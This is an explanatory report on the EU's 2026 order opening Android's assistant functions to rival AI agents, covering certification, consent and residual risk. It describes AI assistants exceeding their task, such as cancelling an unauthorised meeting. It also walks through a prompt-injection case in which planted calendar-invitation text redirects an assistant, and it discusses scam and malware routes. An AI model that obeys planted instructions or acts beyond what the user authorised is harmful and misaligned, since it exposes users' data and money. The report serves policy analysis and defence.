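# How much risk remains when certified AI assistants get access to a phone's system functions

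## What is being opened, and what "residual risk" means here

Gemini, Google's AI assistant, can read the screen of a phone running Android, Google's operating system for phones and tablets. It can also search data that other apps have stored and operate those apps for the user. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, the European Union's executive arm, ordered Google to give the same functions to third-party assistants, meaning AI assistants that other companies make and users install, such as ChatGPT. Google has until 1 August 2027 to comply with most of the order.

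These assistants are agents, which means they can take actions such as sending a message or placing an order as well as answer questions. An agent with broad access to a phone can do a lot of harm, so the Commission's decision includes some safeguards. Google may require certification before it grants access to the most sensitive functions, the user has to consent, and Google can suspend an assistant that endangers people. Regulators, platform owners and security specialists disagree about how much risk remains with these safeguards in place.

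### How Android confines an ordinary app

Android runs each app in a sandbox that isolates it from other apps. According to *Application Sandbox*, in the Android Open Source Project's technical documentation, each app gets its own user ID, much as each person has a separate account on a shared computer, and runs in its own process. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces this separation. If a torch app tries to read a banking app's data or dial a number without permission, the attempt fails because the torch app's user ID lacks the privilege.

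An app must request permission to use anything outside its sandbox. Every app lists the permissions it requires in its manifest, which the Android Open Source Project's *App security* page describes as a control file for the app's main components. According to *System Permissions*, an older guide for developers, an app may not by default read the user's contacts or emails, open another app's files, use the network or keep the device awake.

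An assistant that orders groceries fits this scheme badly. It has to read the shopping list in one app, then find each item and press the buttons in the supermarket's app, and neither the list nor the buttons belong to it. Ordinary permissions tend to cover one kind of data or one piece of hardware, but this job requires something closer to acting as the user. Reading the screen raises the same difficulty, because the content usually belongs to another app and may well be a bank balance or a private chat.

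When an assistant gets these powers, the sandbox still stops it from directly accessing another app's files. But the assistant doesn't need that access, because the operating system shows it the screen and passes on its taps. While an attacker who takes over a torch app gets roughly that app's own access, one who takes over an assistant can do whatever the user could do by hand in the apps the assistant may operate.

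### What the law requires, and why the Commission acted

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is the EU law that requires designated large platforms, called gatekeepers, to open certain functions to rivals. It sets these duties in advance. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, contrasts this approach with case-by-case antitrust enforcement, which can take a decade to produce a remedy. Google has had to meet the DMA's duties for Android since March 2024.

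Interoperability is the ability of different companies' products to work together. The relevant EU duty, Article 6(7), requires a gatekeeper to give other providers, free of charge, effective interoperability with the same hardware and software features that its own services use. The access Gemini gets is therefore the standard for other assistants. Under the integrity exception, the gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to stop interoperability from compromising the integrity of the operating system, the virtual assistant or the features themselves, provided that it justifies those measures.

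That exception mentions only integrity. Article 7 of the same law, on messaging services, has a parallel clause that covers "integrity, security and privacy". The difference could matter a lot for assistants, because a leaked message or an unwanted purchase may leave the operating system intact.

The European Commission's Q&A on its decision, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, gives two reasons for stepping in. Around 60% of European mobile users have Android devices, so Android is a main way for AI services to reach the public. Many key functions, including voice activation and taking actions in other apps, were also "almost exclusively available to Gemini", so a rival with a better model could still offer a worse assistant.

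The Commission acted under Article 8(2), which lets it issue binding decisions specifying the measures a gatekeeper must take. Proceedings of this type do not assess whether the company has complied and cannot end in a fine, according to the Commission's press release, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

Google must open 11 Android features to rival AI services, free of charge, on all Android devices, including those from other manufacturers. The rivals' access must work as well as Google's own, and when Google adds a function to one of these features for its own services, rivals must get it at the same time. Google also may not impose unnecessarily cumbersome settings or additional friction on users. This last rule presumably limits safeguards too, since Google would need a good reason to show rivals' users a warning screen that Gemini's users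 never see.

### The eleven features

The Commission sorts the eleven features into four groups. Google may require certification for five of the features, the restricted ones. An assistant can use the other six, the open features, without a certificate.

| Group | Restricted features | Open features |
|---|---|---|
| Invocation (starting the assistant) | None | Long press on the home button or navigation handle; always-on hotword detection |
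| Context (knowing the user's situation) | Centralised access to app data; context-aware intelligence | Ambient data: continuous input from microphone, camera, screen and speakers |
| Actions (doing things in apps and settings) | Structured on-device integration; screen automation; system integration | None |
| Resources (computing power) | None | System-level on-device models; on-device model implementation; background execution |

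Invocation lets a user call up the assistant of their choice with a wake word, for instance while cooking. Context lets an assistant bring up a flight number from the email app when the user's partner asks for it in a chat. The action features let an assistant order everything on a shopping list from the local supermarket. Resources are less visible to the user. They let a model run on the phone itself, where it can, for instance, summarise a text without an internet connection.

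An assistant can act on a phone in several ways. In structured on-device integration, an app offers the assistant a fixed menu of tasks, such as "send a message" or "create a note", and the assistant picks from it. In screen automation, the assistant works without a menu by imitating a person using the app, in a separate virtual window, while the user does something else. System integration covers the phone's own settings, such as display brightness and Bluetooth.

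A legal analysis from Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) describes the four groups as stages of one loop that Gemini already runs: the user calls it, it takes in the situation, it acts, and the hardware keeps it quick enough to be useful. A rival that lacks any one stage cannot realistically compete, which is why the Commission opened all four. (The same analysis counts 12 features where the Commission counts 11. The discrepancy seems to come from access to Google's own apps, such as Gmail and Maps, which the April draft listed separately and the Commission now places under structured on-device integration.)

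The loop also matters for safety. An assistant that can read everything but take no actions might leak secrets, but it cannot spend money. If it can act but reads only what the user types, strangers have very little opportunity to manipulate it. The difficult case is an assistant that reads text from strangers, acts on the user's accounts and works unwatched in the background, and a useful assistant does all three. A continuous feed from the microphone, camera and screen is classed as open rather than restricted, so consent and general laws such as the EU's data protection regulation protect the user there.

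### Residual risk and three routes to harm

Residual risk is the chance and size of the harm that remains when all the safeguards in question work as designed. For example, the certifier may run every test and the user may read and accept the consent screen, but the assistant still sends a private photograph to the wrong person. Stricter enforcement of the same rules will not remove that risk. Residual risk does not include harm that occurs because a certifier issued a certificate without running its tests, since that safeguard failed and a better certifier would fix it.

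Residual risk depends on both how likely a failure is and how much harm it does. A single failure percentage would hide the difference between an assistant that sets a wrong alarm every week and one that very occasionally empties a bank account. Even a rare failure can affect many people if the assistant is widely used. To take invented numbers, a serious loss that strikes one user in 100,000 each year would strike 100 people a year among 10 million users.

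Residual risk also depends on the baseline. Gemini already has these functions, so a phone carries some risk even without a rival assistant. The total risk from a third-party assistant differs from the extra risk it poses compared with Gemini, and an argument about one does not settle the other.

Harm can arrive by three routes.

The assistant may be malicious. Its maker may have built it to copy messages or watch the screen, and included helpful features to attract users. Or an honest company may sell a popular assistant to a buyer who intends to misuse it and changes its behaviour in an update.

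An attacker may also take control of an honest assistant. The attacker does not need to break into the phone or the company, because it is easier to use prompt injection, which means planting text in a message, web page or file that an AI system wrongly treats as an instruction. This works because the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the assistant has just read all reach the language model as one sequence of text. Developers mark the boundaries between these parts and train models to tell which are instructions, but nothing inside the model enforces the distinction in the way that the kernel enforces the separation between two apps.

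A harmless example shows the steps. Somebody sends the user a calendar invitation for a team lunch and writes in the notes that any AI assistant should turn the screen brightness up to full. When the user later asks what is on this week, the assistant reads the invitation and its notes, treats the instruction as part of its task, and turns up the brightness as well as telling the user about the lunch.

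Nothing in that story broke the sandbox's rules. The user had allowed the assistant to read the calendar and change settings, the calendar app shared its data as it should, and the sender only sent an invitation. If the line had been an instruction to forward the user's latest messages, and the assistant had had access to them, the steps would have been the same.

Finally, an assistant that isn't malicious and hasn't been attacked may still make a mistake or exceed its task. In one of the Commission's examples, a user orders food "as usual". An assistant might take that to mean last Saturday's order, which was for eight guests. An assistant asked to find time for a dentist's appointment might exceed its task by cancelling a meeting, which the user never authorised.

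Distinguishing these routes is useful because a safeguard that works on one may do little for another. Checking a company's identity and record can expose a dishonest one, but it reveals little about whether the company's model will obey an instruction in a calendar invitation. A user who permits an assistant to read the calendar does so without knowing what strangers will write there.

### The timetable, and why nobody has measured the safeguards

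The Commission opened its proceedings on 27 January 2026, with six months to finish. It sent Google its preliminary findings and draft measures on 27 April, and outsiders could comment until 13 May, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. The European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026) asked in particular whether the measures would be effective and complete, how hard they would be to build and whether the deadlines were realistic. It did not single out security. Wolters Kluwer's comparison of the texts shows that the final decision of 16 July added the restricted features and their certification scheme. The decision also moved the deadlines from early 2027 to August 2027.

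On 28 September, Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court in Luxembourg to annul the decision in full or in part (Case T-639/26). Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, said the company was appealing decisions that would "weaken vital security protections on Android" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google appeals against EU order to share data, open Android to AI rivals*, 2026). His warning of "irreversible harm", which appeared in headlines such as Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026), has little to do with assistants. Sood's *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (2026) shows that he was talking about a separate order to share search data with competitors, which the Commission issued on the same day.

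A court action does not by itself suspend a Commission decision, so unless the judges order otherwise these dates stand:

- 1 February 2027: Google publishes draft terms for certification, and outsiders can comment on them.
- 1 May 2027: Google publishes the final terms and starts to accept applications. Each assessment may take up to four weeks.
- 1 August 2027: rival assistants have access to the features, through the next major version, Android 18. The press release speaks of users benefiting "as of July 2027".
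- 1 August 2028: several assistants can listen for their own wake words on one phone at the same time.

The European Union's text also allows the Commission to reopen a specification decision if the facts change materially or the measures prove ineffective.

As of December 2026, the certification scheme is not yet operating. Google does not have to publish draft certification terms for another two months, or accept applications before May. No assistant has been certified, so attackers have had no certified assistant to target. Nobody has measured the safeguards' effect, and for now any estimate of the residual risk has to draw on evidence from other systems.

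## The gates as written: certification, consent and refusal

The Commission's measures for Google put up to three gates in front of an assistant: a certificate, the user's consent and, for two of the features, the agreement of the app whose data or functions the assistant would use. No assistant has been through them yet, so the example here is hypothetical.

Suppose a ten-person company in Ghent makes an assistant called Tern, and a user called Ines has installed it on her Android phone. She wants it to arrange a dinner with two friends. Tern has to find her friends' messages saying which evenings suit them, check her calendar, book a table through a restaurant's app and set the phone to "do not disturb" for the evening. All four steps use restricted features.

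### What an assistant can do without a certificate

Tern can use the six open features before anybody has examined it. Any app can use them, whatever its type or purpose, as Bologa (2026) explains in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door on Privacy*, a commentary for Tech Policy Press. With Ines's consent, Tern can wake when she calls it, run its own model on the phone, keep working while the screen is off, and receive a continuous stream from the microphone, camera and screen. Google asked the Commission to let it restrict these features as well. The Commission declined, reasoning that rivals need only the access that Google's own services have, but it left Google free to ask again.

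The table shows which gates apply to each feature, based on the descriptions in the European Commission's Q&A. A dash means the feature doesn't involve another app.

| Feature | May Google require a certificate? | Does the user's consent apply? | Must the other app agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button or navigation handle | No | Yes | No |
| Always-on hotword detection | No | Yes | – |
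| Centralised access to app data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ambient data | No | Yes, on the same terms as for Google's services | No |
| Structured on-device integration | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for eight Google apps |
| Screen automation | Yes | Yes | No |
| System integration | Yes | Yes | No |
| System-level on-device models | No | Yes | – |
| On-device model implementation | No | Yes | – |
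| Background execution | No | Yes | – |

If Google chooses to require certificates, an assistant will need one for every feature that lets it act on the phone, but not for one of the main ways of watching the phone. Without a certificate, Tern could not book the table, but it could still see Ines's chats as she scrolled through them and, if it had a network connection, send them elsewhere.

The boundary between the two tiers is also less clear than the table suggests. The Commission lists screen contents both as an input to context-aware intelligence, which is restricted, and as a stream of ambient data, which is open. So an assistant that fails certification would seem to keep its view of the screen but lose the processing resources and display space that turn such inputs into suggestions.

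### Applying for a certificate

Tern's maker can apply from 1 May 2027. Paragraph 125 of the measures sets out the eligibility conditions, which Wolters Kluwer's analysis quotes in part.

Some of the conditions concern what the assistant can do. It must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret the user's intent and act on it autonomously. A simple macro that presses the same buttons every morning would presumably fail. This condition determines which systems count as AI assistants but does little for safety, and if anything it favors the systems with the most freedom to go wrong.

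The assistant must also be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", meaning the risks that come with a system that takes actions, most obviously prompt injection. According to Bologa, the measures also address data minimisation, which means collecting no more data than a task requires. Tern, for instance, needs to know which evenings the friends are free, but it doesn't need to keep the rest of the conversation.

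The remaining conditions concern whether the developer is reputable. The company has to show that it "remains abreast of emerging AI-based vulnerabilities", in the words Wolters Kluwer quotes, and that it has procedures for checking how robust its own assistant is. For a ten-person firm, this might mean a written procedure for handling reports from security researchers and an employee whose job is to act on them.

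The wording that Wolters Kluwer quotes focuses more on dishonest developers and outside attackers than on ordinary mistakes, such as booking the wrong Friday. Such mistakes may fall under what the analysis calls "agent and model functional risks", but it mentions no permitted error rate.

Google writes the detailed terms, but its criteria must be transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory, and it may not add further commercial requirements. For example, it could not require Tern to share its revenue to get a certificate. Nor may it reserve a feature for the assistant the user has set as the default.

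Tern's maker can apply to Google or to a trusted certification authority. Either must finish its assessment within four weeks of receiving the application. If the company applied on Monday 3 May, it would have an answer by 31 May, two months before Google has to open the features. The time limit stops Google from holding up a competitor by examining it indefinitely. It also leaves a certifier at most four weeks for security testing, however complicated the assistant is.

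A company that is refused can appeal, but Google appoints the body that hears the appeal. Google also approves the certification authorities and can revoke a certificate, according to Wolters Kluwer's reading of paragraph 134. The analysis concludes that the Commission has returned to Google some of the control it meant to remove.

Google's complaint is nearly the opposite. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who run its Android security, object that an app could gain access to the restricted features through an outside certifier "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". They want certifiers to advise and Google to keep the final decision on approval, suspension and revocation.

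Both descriptions can be accurate, because an outside certifier that Google had approved could pass Tern without asking Google. The accounts of revocation are harder to reconcile. Wolters Kluwer says Google already has the power to revoke certificates, and the two executives say it must keep that power. This matters for the residual risk because, if only the certifier can withdraw a certificate it granted in May, Google could not act on a flaw that researchers discover in June. The terms that Google publishes in February should show how much of this power it believes it has.

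Bologa notes that Google's own services must meet the same eligibility conditions. This gives Google a reason not to make the conditions impossible to meet, since Gemini would have to meet them too, but Google could still favour conditions that suit the way Gemini works. If the conditions are demanding, they also reduce the risk from the assistant already on the phone, and the extra risk from a rival has to be measured against that safer baseline. Much will depend on who examines Gemini, since Google runs one of the certification routes itself.

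Services that are not AI assistants have a separate route to restricted features. A password manager, for example, might fill in a form in another app without being able to reason about what its user intends. The measures cover such products as "Qualified Services" in paragraph 137, and AI assistants as "Qualified AI assistants" in paragraphs 123 to 126. These services don't need the separate route for open features, which are available to every app.

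### What the user consents to

A certificate makes Tern eligible for access, but Ines still has to grant it. The European Commission says that users can explicitly consent to access for any of the features and decide which AI services can use each one. So Ines could give Tern control of the phone's settings but deny it access to the microphone.

Two features give her a finer choice than that. Centralised access covers only data that she and the apps have chosen to share, and structured integration covers only tasks that she and the apps have chosen to make available. She might allow "schedule a meeting" but not "send a message". For screen automation, the Commission's description includes no list of tasks for her to choose from and requires only her consent to the automation. It doesn't specify whether she consents once, for each task, or before each purchase.

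Rivals get ambient data from the microphone, camera and screen "under the same conditions for user consent and awareness" as Google. Awareness presumably means signals such as the green dot that Android shows when an app is using the camera or microphone. Google also may not add extra friction for rivals' users, so the quality of consent for rival assistants depends on the quality of consent for Google's own. Google can strengthen the warnings, but it would probably have to strengthen them for Gemini too.

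Consent also has a limit that no screen design can remove. Ines's friends wrote the messages that Tern reads, and nobody asks them.

### The certification opt-out

If Tern fails its assessment, or its maker never applies, Ines can use the certification opt-out, which lets one uncertified service use restricted features on her own device. Her opt-out for Tern would not apply to her partner's phone, and a second uncertified assistant on her own phone would need a separate opt-out.

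The Commission therefore makes certification a default that each user may override. Kleidermacher and Liderman warn that scammers will talk people into overriding it. Each override applies to only one device, which at least slows such an attack. A malicious developer who deceives a certifier gets access to every phone whose owner installs the app and consents, while one who relies on the override has to persuade each owner to take an extra step. How much protection this adds depends on how many people a scammer can persuade and on what Google may show them before they agree.

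The opt-out replaces the certificate but presumably not the other gates. Ines would still have to consent to each feature, and an app that shares no data with assistants would not share any with an uncertified Tern either.

### Who can refuse, and what each refusal reaches

Google and the certifiers can refuse Tern a certificate or withdraw one. Google also has an emergency power under paragraph 131, which lets it temporarily suspend a certified assistant from the restricted features. It needs a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant has been engaging in practices that can cause immediate harm to users. (Wolters Kluwer quotes the phrase as "several and immediate harm", which is presumably a slip for "severe".)

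All these decisions apply only to the five restricted features. An assistant without a certificate keeps the open features and the ordinary permissions of any Android app. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity already work within those permissions for tens of millions of people a day, according to Kleidermacher and Liderman. If Google discovered that Tern was copying private chats from the screen, suspending it under paragraph 131 would stop it from operating other apps but not from copying the chats. To stop the copying, Google would have to rely on something else, such as the integrity exception or its power to act against malware.

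Ines's own refusal covers more, since she can withhold consent for any of the 11 features. But it applies only to her phone and depends on her noticing a reason to refuse.

The restaurant's app can also refuse, but only for two features. It can block centralised access by not sharing its stored data, and it can block structured integration by not offering a "book a table" function. The European Commission describes screen automation as requiring the user's consent and doesn't mention the app's, so Tern could still open the restaurant's app in a virtual window and press the buttons itself.

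The app's refusal is therefore an odd safeguard. An app that offers a menu of functions controls what an assistant can ask of it. A bank could offer "show my balance" and leave out "make a payment". If the bank offers nothing, the assistant's remaining way in lets it attempt anything the user could do by hand. But Android lets an app mark a window as secure, which keeps the contents out of screenshots, and a bank might use this to stop an assistant from seeing the window. Since rivals get the same access as Google, a block that works against Gemini should also work against Tern.

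App owners can refuse structured integration, but Google must make eight of its own apps available for it: Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone. These apps hold a large share of what an attacker would want from a typical Android phone, and only certification and the user's consent protect them.

Phone manufacturers have no separate veto. They may customise Android and the features as long as their changes do not impede effective interoperability. Manufacturers now choose and vet the AI companies whose products they build deeply into their phones, as Kleidermacher and Liderman point out. From August 2027, an assistant will be able to get comparable access without a manufacturer's approval.

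### What changed between April and July

The April draft was more open. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US think tank, counted 13 feature-specific measures in it, along with general measures for all features. Those general measures already covered consent, integrity and eligibility. In July, the Commission added the restricted tier and a certification procedure for it.

The European Commission also dropped proactive suggestions as a separate item. These are prompts an assistant offers unasked, such as a restaurant tip in the middle of a chat. According to the Commission's consultation page, the draft would have let any third-party application contribute and display such suggestions. The final measures still cover them, but as part of context-aware intelligence, which is more tightly guarded because Google may ask for a certificate.

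Certification is hard to reconcile with what the Commission told Apple a year earlier. In March 2025, when it specified how Apple must open iPhone features to other companies' connected devices, the Commission wrote that a gatekeeper cannot have discretion over which third parties benefit from interoperability. It also said a gatekeeper cannot justify integrity measures by its distrust of third parties, because trust is a subjective assessment that nobody else can verify. The Commission added that lawmakers had considered cyber security and data protection as justifications but settled on integrity alone.

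Wolters Kluwer's analysis calls the Android measures a "blatant contradiction" of that position, since a developer's reputability is largely a matter of trust. The Commission may believe that Google can screen its rivals without creating any friction, which the analysis describes as unlikely, or it may see AI agents as a different kind of risk from headphones. The Commission's Q&A supports the second explanation, because it justifies the eligibility conditions by "exceptional circumstances" and the sensitive nature of the features. Both Google and the developers it rejects can still use the contradiction to challenge the scheme. Google can argue that the Commission has conceded the danger and should have gone further, while a rejected developer can cite the Apple decision.

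Other changes make it harder for outsiders to check on Google. The draft would have required Google to supply public versions of five kinds of report, including monthly ones, as each fell due. The final text requires this only for the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for public versions of the others. The Commission will monitor Google particularly closely for two years, but competitors and security researchers will see less of the reporting than they would have under the draft.

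The draft also specified more of the technical means. For wake words, it required Google to create an API (application programming interface), a documented set of commands through which one program can use another, or open an existing one. The final text requires only that other companies be able to register the sound of their wake word and retrieve it later. Google still has a general duty to document relevant APIs, but for starting the assistant and acting in apps, the Commission now mostly specifies the results Google must achieve.

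An outsider can call an API and see whether it behaves as documented, but checking a result means comparing Tern's behaviour with Gemini's over many tasks. Wolters Kluwer borrows the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz's 1984 distinction between "fire alarm" oversight, in which affected parties raise complaints, and "police patrols", in which the authority looks for problems itself. The final measures rely more on patrols, which take more staff. The looser wording has one advantage for security that the analysis doesn't dwell on, because Google can redesign a vulnerable mechanism without first asking the Commission to change the text.

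### The duties that continue after access

Other EU laws still apply to Tern once it has its access. The DMA imposes obligations on gatekeepers but, as Bologa stresses, gives their rivals no general exemption from other legal duties. Article 8(1) also requires Google to comply with privacy and cyber security law, among others, when it carries out the measures.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, binds companies that decide how and why to process personal data. Tern's maker would need a legal basis for handling Ines's messages. It could use them only for purposes compatible with the one it collected them for, would have to keep them secure, and would normally have 72 hours to notify the regulator of a breach that puts people at risk. These duties remain after she taps "allow". They also cover her friends' messages, which are personal data even though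 the friends have never heard of Tern. A serious violation can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The revised Product Liability Directive covers some of the damage that the GDPR does not. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that companies place on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person who suffers damage from a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, and the manufacturer remains responsible for defects that it introduces through later updates.

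But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. If Tern deleted Ines's photo library because of a defect, she might have a claim. If it sent one of those photos to her employer, she would have to seek compensation under the GDPR instead, because the directive doesn't cover an invasion of privacy by itself. Purely financial losses fall outside the directive too, although spending money wrongly is one of an assistant's more likely failures. If Tern made a booking for eighty guests, Ines would have to rely on contract and consumer law.

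The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, also continues to apply. Under the version the EU adopted in 2024, its main requirements take effect in December 2027, four months after Google has to open the features.

Under these laws, fines and damages come after the harm, whereas a gate such as certification can keep a bad assistant out beforehand. The prospect of paying may make an established company more careful. It will do little to deter a fraudster who plans to disappear, and even a well-meaning firm of ten people may be unable to compensate a million users.

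### Terms that still lack a definition

"Adequately hardened" has no numerical threshold. Suppose testers plant 1,000 malicious instructions in messages and web pages, and Tern obeys five of them, an attack success rate of 0.5%. Whether that is adequate depends on how inventive the testers were, whether they could adapt after each failure, and whether the five successful attacks changed the screen brightness or emptied an account. If a test can settle the matter at all, somebody has to choose the attacks and the pass mark. Wolters Kluwer observes that the Commission can check a permission or an API against its specification, but that a condition like this one requires human judgement, which is slower and less consistent. Two certifiers could reach different conclusions about the same assistant, and a developer would prefer the more lenient one.

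A certificate also describes the assistant as it was when the certifier examined it. Companies often replace the underlying models, sometimes without changing the app on the phone. Neither the Commission's Q&A nor the Wolters Kluwer analysis mentions whether Tern would need a new assessment after such a change. If every new model required one, the four-week procedure could delay updates, including security fixes. If none did, Tern might run on a model that no certifier had tested.

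The suspension power is just as unsettled. Google assembles the "consistent body of evidence" itself, and Wolters Kluwer points out that the measures set no legal standard for it, so it is unclear whether the evidence must be conclusive or only consistent. A low standard would let Google remove a competitor on suspicion, but a high one might keep a dangerous assistant running while Google gathered evidence.

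The wording is also unclear about security flaws. An assistant that "has been engaging in practices" sounds like one whose developer is doing something wrong. But suppose researchers find a sentence that, placed in any email, makes Tern forward the user's inbox. Tern's maker has only shipped a vulnerable product, and perhaps nobody has exploited the flaw yet. Google could suspend Tern that afternoon under a generous reading, since the flaw can plainly cause severe and immediate harm, but under a narrow one it would have to wait for the attacks to begin.

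Paragraph 131, as quoted, also concerns only certified assistants. It is unclear whether Google could suspend an uncertified assistant the same way, even if thousands of users had let it in through the opt-out. It is also unclear whether users could use the opt-out to switch a suspended assistant back on. Ines might try this if Google suspended Tern and she still wanted her dinner booked.

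## What the Commission, the platform owners and outside experts claim

Almost everyone who has taken a public position on the Android decision stands to gain or lose from it. Some of them know Android's internals far better than any outsider, so their warnings deserve attention. But those warnings are predictions about a certification scheme that is not yet running, and several of the best-known objections concern the April draft, which had no such scheme.

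### Who is speaking, and what they stand to gain

The European Commission claims in its press release that the measures contain "robust safeguards" for privacy, device integrity and security. It describes the safeguards but cites no test of them. The Commission wrote the measures and now has to defend them in court. Its stated aim is competition, and a decision that let in few rivals would look like a failure.

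Google first responded with a short statement on the day of the decision, *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*. Kleidermacher and Liderman made the longer case in a post on 5 August. Google has an obvious reason to object, because it would lose Gemini's near-exclusive hold on these features. It would also take much of the blame if Android phones became easier to steal from. Both motives lead it to ask for tight control, so readers can't tell from the request which one matters more.

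Twelve outside experts signed the August post. According to the text above their names, they support Google's call "to deeply consult cybersecurity professionals", which is narrower than endorsing every claim in the post. Seven work for companies that sell testing or certification: DEKRA, Applus+ Laboratories, SGS, NowSecure, NCC Group, Leviathan Security Group and TrustCB. Two more come from the policy firms OpenPolicy and Monument Advocacy, and the other three run or lead the security companies Calif, Copper Horse and Eydle. A stricter scheme would probably bring the testing firms more work, and any that wanted to become a trusted certification authority would need Google's approval. However, their experience also makes the testers more likely to know what a test can catch.

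Apple (2026) sent the Commission a response to the April draft. The company acknowledged that the draft had no legal effect on it, but it is subject to the same article of the DMA and said that applying these measures to the iPhone would be "fundamentally incompatible" with its approach. Some of its arguments, such as those about intellectual property and free-riding, have nothing to do with users' safety. Apple also complained that developers would get access to the phone without effective vetting. This complaint is out of date for the five restricted features but still applies to the open ones.

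Bruegel argues for regulated access on economic grounds. Alba Ribera Martínez, a competition law scholar at VU Amsterdam, makes the most detailed pro-competition criticism of the certification scheme in an analysis published by Wolters Kluwer. She worries mainly that Google will misuse the scheme, and says much less about what a bad assistant could do.

### Whether six features can go without certification

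Kleidermacher and Liderman find it "alarming" that ambient data is among the open features. They write that any unvetted app could get "continuous, hidden background access to microphones and screens", which is what malware developers want.

Apple had described the mechanisms in May. It said that live feeds from the microphone, camera and screen are the building blocks of spyware, and that an attacker today has to trick the user into granting privileged access to them. The draft let the app itself confirm that its wake word had been spoken and decide when to stop recording. Outsiders can also exploit wake words. In 2017 a Burger King television advert activated viewers' Google Home speakers by saying "OK Google" and asking about a hamburger. Apple suggests that a shop could hide an inaudible signal in its music to wake an app and log that the phone's owner was there.

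Apple has a different worry about the long press. Under the draft, an app opened this way would receive a screenshot and could draw its own content over the app underneath. If Ines opened a malicious assistant while using her banking app, it could imitate the bank's page and show her a fake login box.

The European Commission relies on equal treatment, with rivals getting the same live feeds as Google's own services under the same conditions for consent and awareness. In its Q&A, it adds that Google remains responsible for protecting Android's integrity and that it expects users to choose between assistants partly on privacy and security.

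This fully answers the question about competition but leaves a gap on safety, because giving every maker the same access as Google does not make them all equally trustworthy. Regulators can identify and fine Google, which makes Gemini, but the open features are available to every maker, including one that registered last week under a false name.

Still, "hidden" is hard to reconcile with the requirement of equal awareness. Android has barred idle background apps from using the microphone and camera since version 9, and since version 14 apps must ask permission before each screen-recording session. Rivals can claim any exemption from such limits that Google gives its own services, but if Google accepts the limits for Gemini, it has a good argument for keeping them for everyone. The size of the new danger therefore depends partly on privileges that Google chose to give itself and could give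 up.

Apple's overlay example is weaker than it first looks. According to Apple's own footnotes, Android by default blocks taps that pass through an untrusted overlay, and an app can refuse to let other apps draw over it. A bank could use that protection, provided Google designs the long press so that the protection still works when the user calls up an assistant.

The Commission seems to have listened to Apple on one feature. Apple warned that letting outside developers run their own models through Android's privileged interfaces would give malicious code a way in. The draft required Google to share the privileged interfaces used by AICore, Google's own system for running models on the phone. The final text, as Wolters Kluwer quotes it, instead requires equal functionality and excludes functions "available only to internal operating system components".

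Apple's other complaint about on-device models is that the draft gave Google no apparent means of excluding bad actors from Google's own models. Apple mentioned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The people harmed may not own an Android phone, so the phone user's consent would not protect them.

The objections to the open features are hardest to answer on consent, because it is the only safeguard specific to those features. Apple argues that a screen that honestly explained continuous access to the microphone and screen would have to be long and alarming, and that the Commission would then treat it as friction. Under the draft, Google had to avoid "unnecessary recurring prompts" and let developers ask for consent inside their own apps, in their own words, so a dishonest developer could make the request as reassuring as it liked. The Commission's rule addresses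 a real concern, since a platform owner can use warnings to scare people away from a competitor. But if the rule also stops Google from reminding Ines in March what she allowed in January, it weakens the only safeguard she has for that feature.

### Whether the opt-out is "a gift to scammers"

In Google's post, Kleidermacher and Liderman call loopholes such as the certification opt-out "a gift to scammers". A caller claiming to be from a bank's fraud department could ask the victim to install a "security assistant", guide her through the settings to the opt-out and then have the assistant operate her banking app. Ashwini Rao, the head of Eydle and one of the twelve signatories, adds that consent fatigue gets worse when an agent works through many steps and asks for consent at each one.

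The Commission's principle is that users decide which services to use and what each may access. There are practical reasons to apply it here by giving users an opt-out. Without one, a refusal by Google or a certifier would be final, even for a user who had written the assistant herself. A volunteer project may have no company whose reputation can be checked, so the opt-out may be its only way to get access. The opt-out also limits what Google can gain by refusing a competitor unfairly, although few ordinary users are likely to look for the setting.

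How much the opt-out helps scammers depends on what they can already do. Apple cites SharkBot, a criminal program that misused Android's accessibility functions, which help people with disabilities operate a phone. SharkBot read the contents of other apps, intercepted login codes and filled in bank transfers. So criminals could operate other people's apps without a certificate long before the Commission's order.

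However, Apple's example doesn't fully answer Google's objection. According to the same document, Google put new restrictions on apps' use of the accessibility functions in March 2026. If Google is closing one route while the Commission requires it to open another, scammers may switch to the new one. They might even prefer it, because an agent that can navigate any app would save them from writing separate code for every bank.

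Google will have some influence over which it is. The measures forbid unnecessary friction, so Google can still add friction that it can justify. A waiting period, or a block on using the opt-out during a phone call, would interrupt the script described above and barely inconvenience a hobbyist. Whether the Commission would accept either is unknown.

### Whether outside certifiers may admit an assistant without Google

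Kleidermacher and Liderman write that certification without strong enforcement by the platform is "mere security theater". They would leave the final decision with Google because, they argue, it and the phone makers have threat intelligence, can see how devices behave in use, and are directly accountable to users. They also think the field is too young for outsiders to apply a settled standard. The European standards body ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI systems only in December 2025, and Google believes they do not yet address the particular risks of agents.

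Apple made a similar argument against the draft, which allowed vetting only by an independent third party. It said this "removes the referee from the pitch" and leaves nobody with the authority and expertise to enforce safeguards. Apple borrowed the phrase "many hands" from the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of regulators that has warned that responsibility for AI can be spread so widely that nobody clearly holds it.

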